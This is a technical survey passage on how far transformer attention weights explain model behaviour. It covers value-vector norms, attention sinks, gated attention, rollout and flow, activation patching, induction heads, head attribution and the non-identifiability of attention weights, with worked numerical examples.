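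Researchers studying newer language models more often disable attention heads than rearrange weights, but some still compare raw attention weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model told not to use a particular word. When the model strongly favored the word, the average weight on its mention in the instruction was 0.011 if the model went on to use it and 0.012 if the model avoided it. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. Attention at the point where the model used or avoided the word therefore did not distinguish failures from successes.

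## What a weight leaves out: value vectors, sink tokens and mixing across layers

### The length of the value vectors

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on the length of its value vector as well as on its weight. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.01 gives a contribution of length 0.006. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 gives one of length 0.2. The second contribution is about 33 times as long, yet a heat map of the weights would show the first token as six times as important. Pruthi and colleagues saw this in models trained to hide their use of pronouns, where longer vectors made up for very small weights. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) looked for the same effect in models that had not been trained to mislead.

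They wrote a head's output for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that token i gives token j, and f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. In place of the weight, they proposed measuring the length of the whole term, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖. They call this norm-based analysis, because a norm is a length. The outputs of heads add up, so the measure also works for a whole layer: add token j's terms across the heads, then take the length of the sum.

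Kobayashi and colleagues applied it to BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's input includes a classification token at the start and a separator token after each paragraph, and earlier studies had found that these tokens and punctuation marks receive very large weights. Their contributions, measured by length, were generally small. For separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words, so the two largely cancelled out for separators. This explains why earlier work had found that changing the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions of masked words.

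Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), but the weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). A heat map of BERT's weights therefore tends to overstate what common words contribute.

In a German–English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each word the model had just written with the German word that had either the largest attention weight or the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8 per cent using weights and 25.0 per cent using vector lengths, compared with 28.4 per cent for the word aligner fast-align. The lengths therefore give more accurate information about which words translate each other, but this doesn't show which words the model's output depends on.

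The norm-based measure describes what a head mixes more fully than the weights do, but it is still incomplete. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them, yet both receive a high score. The measure also does not cover anything after the head's output, and later layers may respond strongly to a short vector and hardly at all to a long one.

### Why weight collects on a token with nothing to offer

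The softmax makes it hard for a head to contribute nothing, but a head can come close by placing a large weight on a token whose value vector is very short. Its weights cannot all be zero, because they are positive and sum to 1. Equal weights don't generally work either, because the output is then the average of all the value vectors, which is rarely zero.

Suppose a head is processing the last of 100 tokens, and the first token has a score of 8 while all the others have 0. The exponential of 8 is about 2,981, so the first token receives 2,981/3,080 of the weight, or 97 per cent. If its value vector has length 0.01 and the others have length 1, the head's output is at most about 0.04 long, so the head contributes almost nothing when it attends mostly to the first token. If one of the other tokens instead scores 12, that token receives 98 per cent of the weight, and the output is close to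 its value vector.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens attention sinks. They averaged attention in Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences and found that recent tokens received more attention in the first two layers, while the first token dominated in every head of the later layers. They argue that surplus weight has to be assigned to some token, and that the first token receives it because every later token can attend to it.

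To test whether the first tokens mattered for their content or their position, they ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book while keeping only part of the text in memory. They measured perplexity, which is 1 for perfect prediction and rises as predictions get worse.

| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

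Line breaks worked almost as well as the original words, so position mattered far more than content. The experiment also shows that importance measures can disagree badly about a sink. Removing the sink ruins the predictions, because the softmax then spreads the sink's weight over tokens that should have received little. Leave-one-out would therefore rank the sink as very important, while the norm-based measure would rank it as unimportant. Token 3 in the first section's three-token example behaved the same way.

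According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's key vector is short but points in much the same direction as the queries of other tokens. Its score is therefore high almost regardless of which token is attending. The key acts as a constant bias, so the sink's large weight does not come from a match in content.

### What sinks do for a model

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Each attention layer blends token vectors, and in a deep model with a long input, repeated blending can make the vectors too similar to tell apart. They derive a bound on how much a change in one token can affect another. To calculate it, they multiply the attention weights along each path between the two tokens and add up the products. Weight on a sink leaves less for all the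 other paths.

For example, one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise puts its weight on the marker that starts the text. In the text examined, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head changes the token vectors substantially when it attends to the apostrophe and barely when it attends to the marker.

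The theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8 was 46 per cent with 8 billion parameters, 73 per cent with 70 billion and 78 per cent with 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues also describe the last figure as almost 80 per cent of the attention, but it is a share of heads, and it guarantees only that the first token receives about 63 per cent of the attention. In small models they trained, sinks hardly formed with a context of 128 tokens and became much more common with longer contexts.

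Their most direct test of mixing provides weaker evidence. They changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the model when they had removed the start marker. But removing the marker can break a model. When they removed it from a model they had trained with a fixed start marker, the sink disappeared and the prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma may therefore have occurred because the model no longer worked properly.

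*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports the simpler idea of an off position with a proof. The proof uses an artificial task in which a model must act when a trigger token appears and do nothing otherwise. A single-layer softmax model can bring its error close to zero only by putting nearly all its attention on a fixed sink at every position without a trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must do this for at least one position without a trigger. If the softmax is replaced by a function that can return zero for every token, the sink is no longer necessary.

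Researchers agree less about how a model builds a sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces sinks in Llama and Qwen models to a few extremely large components in certain tokens' vectors. Layer normalisation makes these vectors nearly constant, so a head can easily distinguish them from the others. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that no single mechanism accounts for sinks in all models.

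### Heat maps with and without the sink

In a model with a strong sink, most heat maps look alike, with one dark column at the first token and faint differences elsewhere. Deleting that column and rescaling the rest can make the map more misleading. If a head gives 99 per cent of its weight to the sink and 0.6 per cent to some word, rescaling raises that word's share to 60 per cent, although the head has almost no effect.

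Sinks also distort average attention weights. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how average attention falls with distance. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, tokens 95 places back received 87 per cent less weight than tokens 5 places back. At 100 places, the average was 3.7 times that at 5 places. They excluded that distance because, in their sampling, it could land on the first token of the text.

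A change to the architecture can largely remove the sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to each head. After the head has computed its weighted average, the gate multiplies every component of the result by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's vector. A gate near 0 silences the head whatever its weights are. They compared several designs in models with 15 billion parameters:

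| Gate | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| On each head's output, one number per component | 4.8% |
| On each head's output, one number per head | 7.3% |
| On each head's output, shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| On the value vectors, before averaging | 29.7% |
| On each head's output, the same for every input | 36.4% |
| On each head's output, restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% |

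The pattern fits the explanation that a sink is an off position. The sink nearly disappears only when the model can shut off each head separately for each token, and a gate that never falls below 0.5 leaves it almost unchanged. Gating the value vectors reduced the average largest component of the token vectors from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7 per cent of the weight. In the dispute about how sinks arise, Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks can form without extreme components.

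The best gate also improved the model's predictions, lowering perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the evidence covers models of up to 15 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the findings may not hold for the larger models and longer texts now in use.

In layer 21, the first token's share of the weight fell from 83 to 4 per cent, so the dark column disappears from the heat map and nearly all the weight goes to the other tokens. But the new map doesn't show the effect of the gate. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, in a similar design, the gate acts after the softmax and controls only how strongly each head contributes. The weights still sum to 1 even when the gate removes most of a head's output, and the average gate value in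 Qiu and colleagues' best model was only 0.116.

A gated head could therefore give 90 per cent of its weight to one word and pass on almost nothing. In an ungated model, heavy weight on the first token at least suggests that a head is idle, whereas in a gated model an idle head's weights may look like those of an active one. If the gate is a single number per head, multiplying the weights by it corrects comparisons between heads and leaves the ranking of tokens within a head unchanged. A gate with one number per component can change that ranking, because it may suppress the components in which one token's value vector is large and keep those in which another token's is large.

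### Positions that hold more than one token

The norm-based measure and the gate both concern what happens within a single head, and neither deals with the mixing of tokens described in the previous section. In an upper layer, the heat map column labeled "bank" stands for the vector at the position of "bank", which may by then also carry information about "river".

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT on 408 examples with an average of 58 tokens. They calculated how strongly each vector inside the model responds to a small change in each input token, and expressed each response as a share of that vector's total.

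| | After layer 1 | After layer 6 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of the position's own token | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Positions where another token has the largest share | 0% | 18% | 30% |

Even after the last layer, a position's own token usually had the largest share, and 10.7 per cent is about six times an equal share among 58 tokens. Most of the rest came from nearby tokens, although distant ones contributed more in the upper layers.

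Brunner and colleagues also tested whether they could still identify the token a vector started from. They trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input vectors, then picked the closest token in the same text. This recovered the right token 93 per cent of the time. A position can therefore remain recognisable even when most of what influences it comes from elsewhere, so labelling it with its word is reasonable, although a weight on the position also covers other words.

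The exact percentages depend on the method. They come from gradients, which measure sensitivity to very small changes. Kobayashi and colleagues object that these gradients ignore the size of the input, just as attention weights ignore the length of the value vectors. Brunner and colleagues also prove that different attention weights can produce the same head output, a separate problem from mixing.

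### Tracing weights back to the input

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the weights of an upper layer back to the input tokens. Both account for the residual connection by giving the attention weights and the token's existing vector equal shares, so each layer's matrix becomes (A + I)/2, where A is the average of the heads' weight matrices. I is the identity matrix, in which every token has a weight of 1 on itself. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer down:

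R = (A_L + I)/2 × … × (A₂ + I)/2 × (A₁ + I)/2

Row i of R gives the share of the final vector at position i that rollout assigns to each input token. Each row sums to 1.

Take three tokens and two layers. In layer 1, token 2 gives 0.8 of its weight to token 1 and 0.2 to itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In layer 2, token 3 gives 0.8 to position 2 and 0.2 to itself. After the adjustment for the residual connection, position 2 consists of 0.4 token 1 and 0.6 token 2 after the first layer, and position 3 is still entirely token 3. In layer 2, position 3 takes 0.4 from position 2 and 0.6 from itself. Its final row is therefore

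0.4 × (0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.16, 0.24, 0.60).

Token 3's attention weight on token 1 is zero in both layers, but rollout assigns token 1 a share of 0.16 because token 1's content reaches token 3 through position 2.

Attention flow treats the same adjusted weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow between position 3 and each input token separately. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The path to token 1 has two pipes of capacity 0.4, so its flow is 0.4, whereas rollout multiplies the two weights to get 0.16.

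| Position 3 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights in layer 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Attention rollout | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Attention flow | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The flows don't sum to 1, because the paths to tokens 1 and 2 share a pipe and each calculation uses all of it.

Neither method uses the value vectors. If the value vector at position 2 were almost zero in layer 2, position 3 would receive almost nothing from tokens 1 and 2, but every number in the table would stay the same. Both methods also assume an equal split between attention and the residual connection, although a layer may add a vector much longer or shorter than the existing one. They leave out the feed-forward networks, which can erase or amplify what a position has collected. Neither method can show that a token counts against a prediction, because none of the numbers are negative.

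Sinks make rollout especially misleading. Suppose that in each of 12 layers, every token places an average of 0.8 of its weight on the first token. The adjustment halves this to 0.4, so the share left for all other input tokens shrinks by a factor of 0.6 at each layer. After 12 layers that share is 0.6¹², or 0.2 per cent, and rollout assigns the other 99.8 per cent to a token that may have contributed almost nothing. Abnar and Zuidema developed their methods on models without a left-to-right mask. They warn that with such a mask, both methods favour early tokens and need a correction for how many tokens each position can attend to.

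Their main experiment used a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They compared the weights of the classification token with leave-one-out importance, which they measured by replacing each word in turn with an "unknown" token. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
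| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the top layer, both methods agree with leave-one-out far better than the raw weights do. But the raw weights of the first layer, where little mixing has occurred, do almost as well as rollout through all six layers. Their correlations with gradients are also close, at 0.53 for the first layer's raw weights and 0.54 for full rollout. On this task, tracing the weights through the whole model gained little over reading the first layer, although a user could not have known that in advance.

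The improvement also nearly disappeared in DistilBERT, a pretrained model that is larger than the previous one but smaller than BERT. On 100 film-review sentences, Abnar and Zuidema found top-layer correlations with gradients of 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises them for comparing their methods only with raw attention, and for not using any benchmark whose correct answers are independent of the model. It instead proposes relevance propagation, which combines relevance scores for each head with gradients to explain a particular predicted class.

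## Intervening on attention in large language models

Rollout, attention flow and vector norms each derive a better attention map from a single run of a model. A causal test instead changes part of the computation during the run, such as a head's attention weights or output, and measures how the prediction changes. The erasure tests on text classifiers worked this way, but those classifiers had only one set of attention weights per text. A large language model has hundreds or thousands of heads, so researchers also have to choose where to intervene.

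### Heads, edges and borrowed activations

Head ablation removes a whole head's contribution. According to Kadem and Zheng, Michel and colleagues ablated BERT's 144 heads one at a time in 2019 and found that most contributed little. In the same year, Voita and colleagues gave each head a switch that the model learned to set during training, with a penalty for using many heads. Both methods act on whole heads, so they don't show whether any particular attention weight matters.

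Researchers can test a single attention weight by blocking its edge, the connection through which token i takes in content from token j. They set the edge's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight 0 and raises token i's other weights in proportion. In the previous section's two-layer example, token 3 gave no weight to token 1 but received its content through position 2. Blocking the edge from position 3 to position 1 would therefore change nothing, but blocking the edge from position 3 to position 2 in the second layer would stop position 3 from receiving content from either token. Blocking every edge to a token, in all layers and heads, has much the same effect as deleting the token from the text.

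Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations in one run with those from another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then runs the Italy prompt again with one head's output replaced by its output from the France run. If this makes "Paris" more likely, the head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Its attention weights may have been identical in both original runs, because "France" and "Italy" occupy the same position, so a heat map of the weights could show no difference.

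Patching needs a new run for every component. GPT-2 Small has about 9,500 pairs of heads in different layers, and larger models have far more. *Attribution Patching* describes a shortcut that estimates every patch from two forward passes and one backward pass:

change in m ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here m is the measured quantity, a is an activation in the run to be patched, and a′ is the same activation in the other run. The estimate assumes that m responds linearly to changes in a, so, like any gradient, it can miss an effect where the response has levelled off.

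### Induction heads

An induction head's attention pattern matches its function. If "Jane Okafor" appears in a text and "Jane" appears again later, the head attends from the second "Jane" to "Okafor" and makes "Okafor" more likely as the next word.

The head can do this because an earlier head has added information to the vector at "Okafor" that marks it as the token after "Jane". The key at "Okafor" then matches the query at the second "Jane". The value vector at "Okafor" encodes that token, and the output matrix turns this into a higher score for the same token. So the weight on "Okafor" shows both which position the head reads from and which token's score it raises.

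Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used HeadVis, a tool for browsing a head's behaviour across a broad sample of text, to look for induction heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They ranked heads by an induction score, the average weight a head gives to token pairs that fit the literal induction pattern. Induction heads in early layers mostly copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely, for example across languages or between "aunt" and "uncle". In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before.

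To explain why a head attends where it does, Luger and colleagues used a method that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had described the year before. It starts from features, directions in a model's vectors that tend to correspond to a recognisable property of the text. If features account for the vectors of tokens i and j, the query is a sum of parts q₁, q₂ and so on, one for each feature active at token i. The key is likewise a sum of parts k₁, k₂ and so on. The attention score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

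score = Σₐ Σ_b qₐ · k_b / √d

For "gleam", the largest term paired an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. Once the head had found that position, it promoted another line break, just as a literal induction head would. The heat map shows that the two positions are linked, but not that rhyme created the link. The decomposition also doesn't measure how much the prediction depends on the head, so measuring that still requires an ablation.

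### The same head on a narrow task and on ordinary text

Researchers usually study an attention head on one task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Luger and colleagues conclude that results from a narrow task rarely match how the head behaves on broad data.

One of their examples is a head that earlier work had studied for its role in tracking line width. On ordinary text, it also connects the two tokens that make up a year ("1" and "776") and the pieces of long words ("interpret" and "ability"). Ablating it on a line-width task would show only its role in tracking line width. Luger and colleagues also tried different years in the same prompt and found, unexpectedly, that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

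One head is known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seemed to find and copy whatever the model had marked as relevant, including labels in a classification task and names in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one general function, but they examined only a handful of examples.

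Their last case shows how easily a heat map's caption can mislead. One head often attended between place names and seemed to detect the odd one out. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one of them was foreign, the head put the most weight from the country's name on the foreign city 98 per cent of the time. In ordinary text, however, the same head put a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on the word "a".

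The passage was about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had moved information from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a", so the later head was in effect comparing Ivory Coast with Zambia. This is an example, in a single head, of the mixing problem described in the previous section. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. The median weight for the other 51 African countries they tried was 0.27.

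*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) has since made more than 36,000 heads in 37 models available for this kind of inspection.

### Replacing a head's weights with a program

If a description of a head is accurate, we should be able to compute the head's weights from it and put them back into the model. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried this with BERT, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They gave a language model a summary of each head's weights on simple stories and asked it for a Python program that would produce similar weights from the text alone.

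They measured similarity by adding up the smaller of the real and predicted weights for every pair of tokens, then dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54 per cent. When they matched each head with the best program from the whole collection, the average overlap was 79 per cent in the Llama model. For GPT-2, the paper gives 69 per cent in one place and 61 per cent in another. The best program for a GPT-2 head was nearly always one written for a different head, which suggests that many heads follow the same few simple patterns, such as attending to the first token.

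Hayes and colleagues then replaced the weights of the best-matched heads while leaving their value vectors alone. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average. In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing the weights did less damage than deleting the same heads. In TinyLlama, replacement and deletion did equal damage up to about a quarter of the heads. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the first heads they replaced were mostly attention sinks, which a model can largely do without.

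They also claim that the programs capture the role of 30 to 40 per cent of heads almost completely, because replacing that many heads with programs did not significantly lower scores on question-answering benchmarks. But deleting heads did no more harm to those scores than replacing them, up to about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. The benchmarks therefore can't show whether a program describes a head well or the task just doesn't need that head.

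A control experiment gives clearer evidence that attention weights matter. When Hayes and colleagues replaced only 5 to 10 per cent of heads with programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent. Wrong weights did far more damage than removing the heads, presumably because heads that normally add little then added irrelevant content to every token. This is consistent with the small effects of shuffling weights in text classifiers, where the hidden states often held much the same information as one another.

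### Shifting attention towards function words

Dangal and Shakya changed the weights less drastically, to test whether average attention over all layers and heads measures something the model depends on. They hypothesized that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) relay context from one clause to the next. If this works through attention, giving these tokens more attention should help the model use earlier text. They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every function token, in every head of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models.

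At the strongest setting, the average weight on function tokens five places back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller LLaMA model. Dangal and Shakya describe this as a 16 to 24 per cent increase in attention mass. The increase is relative to a small average, so it doesn't mean that 16 to 24 per cent of all attention moved. It is also surprisingly small, because adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4. If function tokens began with 30 per cent of a head's weight, each would end up with about 2.5 times its original weight.

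| Model | Random seeds | Effect of more attention to function tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | 1.6 points better at distances of 10–30 tokens, 0.3 points worse at 40–90 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5.0 points worse |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention largely describes what a model does without controlling it. Their experiment gives this only limited support. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, whereas many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. They report the outcome as a percentage of "degradation", but their formula for it measures how attention falls with distance, not how predictions get worse, so it is unclear how directly the table measures behaviour. Applying the same push to every head could also help in some heads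 and do harm in others, and the overall effect would hide both.

They also tested retrieval by giving the model four facts about invented people and checking whether it ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen 25 per cent of the time by chance. The table shows the results at a distance of 80 tokens.

| Model | Fall in average attention, from 5 to 80 tokens | Correct name ranked first |
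|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |

The model whose attention fell least did best, as one would expect if attention mattered, although Dangal and Shakya argue that the difference between OPT and LLaMA is the opposite of what the attention curves predict. Comparing three models that differ in many other ways can't settle whether attention matters. OPT's own results fit their conclusion better, because its retrieval improved from 36 per cent at 10 tokens to 84 per cent at 80 while its average attention fell. However, changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

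Function tokens themselves seem to matter in OPT. Replacing the prepositions in the preceding 50 tokens with line breaks lowered the probability of a later word by 0.094, while replacing the same number of content words lowered it by 0.063. Dangal and Shakya infer that function tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, not through the attention they receive. These two effects are hard to separate because that information can reach later positions only through attention.

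### Learning which heads predict the effect of removal

Averaging treats every head as equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head its own coefficient, fitted so that the weights predict what happens when part of a prompt is removed. The parts, which they call sources, can be tokens or whole sentences. For each source s and head h, they add up the weights on the source's tokens and average the total over the tokens of the response. If aₕ(s) is the result and θₕ is the head's coefficient, the source's score is

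score(s) = Σₕ θₕaₕ(s)

Suppose head A gives sentence 1 a weight of 0.6 and sentence 2 a weight of 0.1, while head B gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging the heads ranks sentence 2 higher (0.45 against 0.35). If only head A's weights reflect which sentences the model uses, the fit should give head B a coefficient near 0, and sentence 1 then ranks higher.

To fit the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues let the model answer a prompt and then blocked attention to a random selection of sources in all layers and heads, with each source having an even chance of being blocked. They recorded the probability of the original answer under this blocking, and repeated this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. For every run, they added up the scores of the unblocked sources. They adjusted the coefficients until these totals correlated as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities, converted to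 logits. Fitting takes about 64,000 runs, but scoring a new answer afterwards takes less than half the time of one run.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities when they removed sources at random. On both measures, the method consistently beat average attention and gradients, and it did about as well as a separate model fitted to each answer from at least 32 ablations. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself. The method did well even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly.

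Raw attention weights therefore contain a good deal of information about what the output depends on, but a heat map doesn't show which heads hold it, so the ablations were used to identify them. A high coefficient doesn't prove that a head influences the answer, because the head's weights might only correlate with those of other heads that do. Because the scores are additive, they can't represent redundancy, such as two sentences that state the same fact.

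The method's accuracy also depends on how it is measured. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) cautions that measures of this kind favour methods based on removal, and finds that rankings depend on what the model already knows as well as on the prompt. In a less circular test by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved the models' answers to questions that require two passages from a larger set. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images, using the weights of all heads to predict the effect of blocking attention to a region.

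### Treating the weights as constants

Relevance propagation requires no ablations and accounts for value vectors and feed-forward networks. It starts with the model's output score, divides it among the inputs to the last step in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this backwards through the layers until the whole score has reached the input tokens.

Attention complicates the division, because a head multiplies weights by values and both depend on the input. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, assigns half of the relevance to the weights and half to the values. It passes the weights' half back through the softmax and splits it equally between queries and keys. An older rule, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. In the first section's three-token example, CP-LRP gives tokens 1 and 2 a relevance of 0.422 each, which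 equals the effect of setting that token's value vector to zero. AttnLRP gives them 0.211 each through the values and sends the remaining 0.422 in total back through the weights.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the relevances assigned by equal splitting can depend on the order of multiplication. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying 2 by 3 first gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 by 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one of the numbers to zero removes the full 24.

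They also compared the methods with leave-one-out importance in BERT on the SST and IMDb film reviews. The table shows the average correlations.

| Method | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On SST, treating the weights as constants more than doubled the agreement, mostly because of changes in the middle and later layers. The weights may still matter, since leave-one-out includes any effect a word has through them. You and your colleagues attribute AttnLRP's lower agreement to its softmax rule, which uses a linear approximation. When several scores are large and similar, the approximation can miss how much the weights would change if a word were removed. Another test, removing words in order of relevance, slightly favoured AttnLRP on SST and CP-LRP on IMDb, so neither rule is consistently better. All of these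 comparisons used BERT.

On IMDb, the choice of rule made almost no difference to the correlation. You et al. suggest that longer texts may contain more correlated features. If so, part of the disagreement may arise because leave-one-out understates the importance of words that can substitute for each other.

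## When different weights give the same output

Researchers can test whether a model's output depends on its attention weights by blocking or shifting them. Linear algebra guarantees that some of these changes leave the output the same, so they don't need to be tested. Brunner and colleagues call a head's weights on a given text identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. They prove that the weights are not identifiable in long texts.

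### Counting the free directions

Take a text of n tokens. Let A be the matrix of a head's attention weights, and let row j of a second matrix, T, be token j's value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. The head's output is then AT. Adding a matrix B to the weights gives

(A + B)T = AT + BT

so the output stays the same exactly when BT = 0. This means that every row of B must lie in the left null space of T, which has n − rank(T) dimensions. The rank of T cannot exceed the number of components in a value vector, d_v, because multiplying by the output matrix cannot add independent directions. If n is larger than d_v, each token's weights can therefore change in at least n − d_v independent directions without affecting the output.

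BERT's heads have value vectors of 64 components, and its texts can be up to 512 tokens long. At full length, each token's weights can change in at least 448 independent directions without changing the head's output. In a left-to-right model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens have more of these directions.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) checked the rank in a one-layer transformer trained on IMDb film reviews. The rank rose with text length up to 64 tokens and then stayed at 64. Many of those 64 directions may matter little. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) found that in the final layer of a pretrained model, most heads needed fewer than half of the available dimensions to capture 90 per cent of the variance in their value vectors.

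Attention weights must also sum to 1, so each row of B must sum to 0. This adds one equation and leaves at least n − d_v − 1 free directions, or 447 in the BERT example. The weights also cannot be negative, which limits how far they can move in any of these directions. Softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough step in any free direction is allowed, and there are infinitely many alternatives. If a head puts practically all its weight on one token, a substantially different set of weights can give the same output only if that token's value vector is close to a weighted average of other tokens' value vectors.

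Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) apply the same argument to long contexts in *Inference Time Context Sparsity*. A head would need vectors with about a million components to give a different output for every possible set of weights over a million tokens. They see this as a reason to let models attend to far fewer tokens. But a head only has to pass on a useful average, which it can do without preserving the weights.

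These counts refer to the head's own output. The final prediction constrains the weights even less. In the two-class classifiers of the 2019 dispute, the weights for an average IMDb review of 179 words could change in 177 independent directions without changing the prediction.

### Exact copies

In the first section's three-token example with e = 0, the rows of T are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), if we leave out the output matrix. The rank is 2, so there is one free direction, (1, −1, 0), which moves weight from token 2 to token 1. Its entries sum to 0, so the weights still sum to 1. The head's actual weights are 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155, but any split of the 0.845 between tokens 1 and 2 gives the same output, (0.845, 0.155).

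The general formula gives 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 here, but this is only the minimum freedom to change the weights without changing the output. Copies add freedom in a text of any length, so even a text shorter than the head dimension may not have identifiable weights. In practice, position information usually makes two occurrences of the same word differ slightly, so exact copies are rarer than near-copies.

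Moving a copy's weight is not the same as removing the copy. Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, give an exact formula for what happens when a model drops some tokens and rescales the remaining weights:

change in output = dropped weight × (new output − average value of the dropped tokens)

Dropping token 2 gives a new output of (0.731, 0.269), so the change is 0.422 × (−0.269, 0.269), or about (−0.114, 0.114). The first component is the leave-one-out effect from the first section. Moving token 2's weight to token 1 would have left the output unchanged, so dropping a token can still change the output even when its weight could move to another token with no effect.

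### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that lies in the null space. They subtract from each row of A its projection onto the null space and call the result effective attention. Effective attention gives the same head output as the original weights, and two sets of weights with the same output have the same effective attention.

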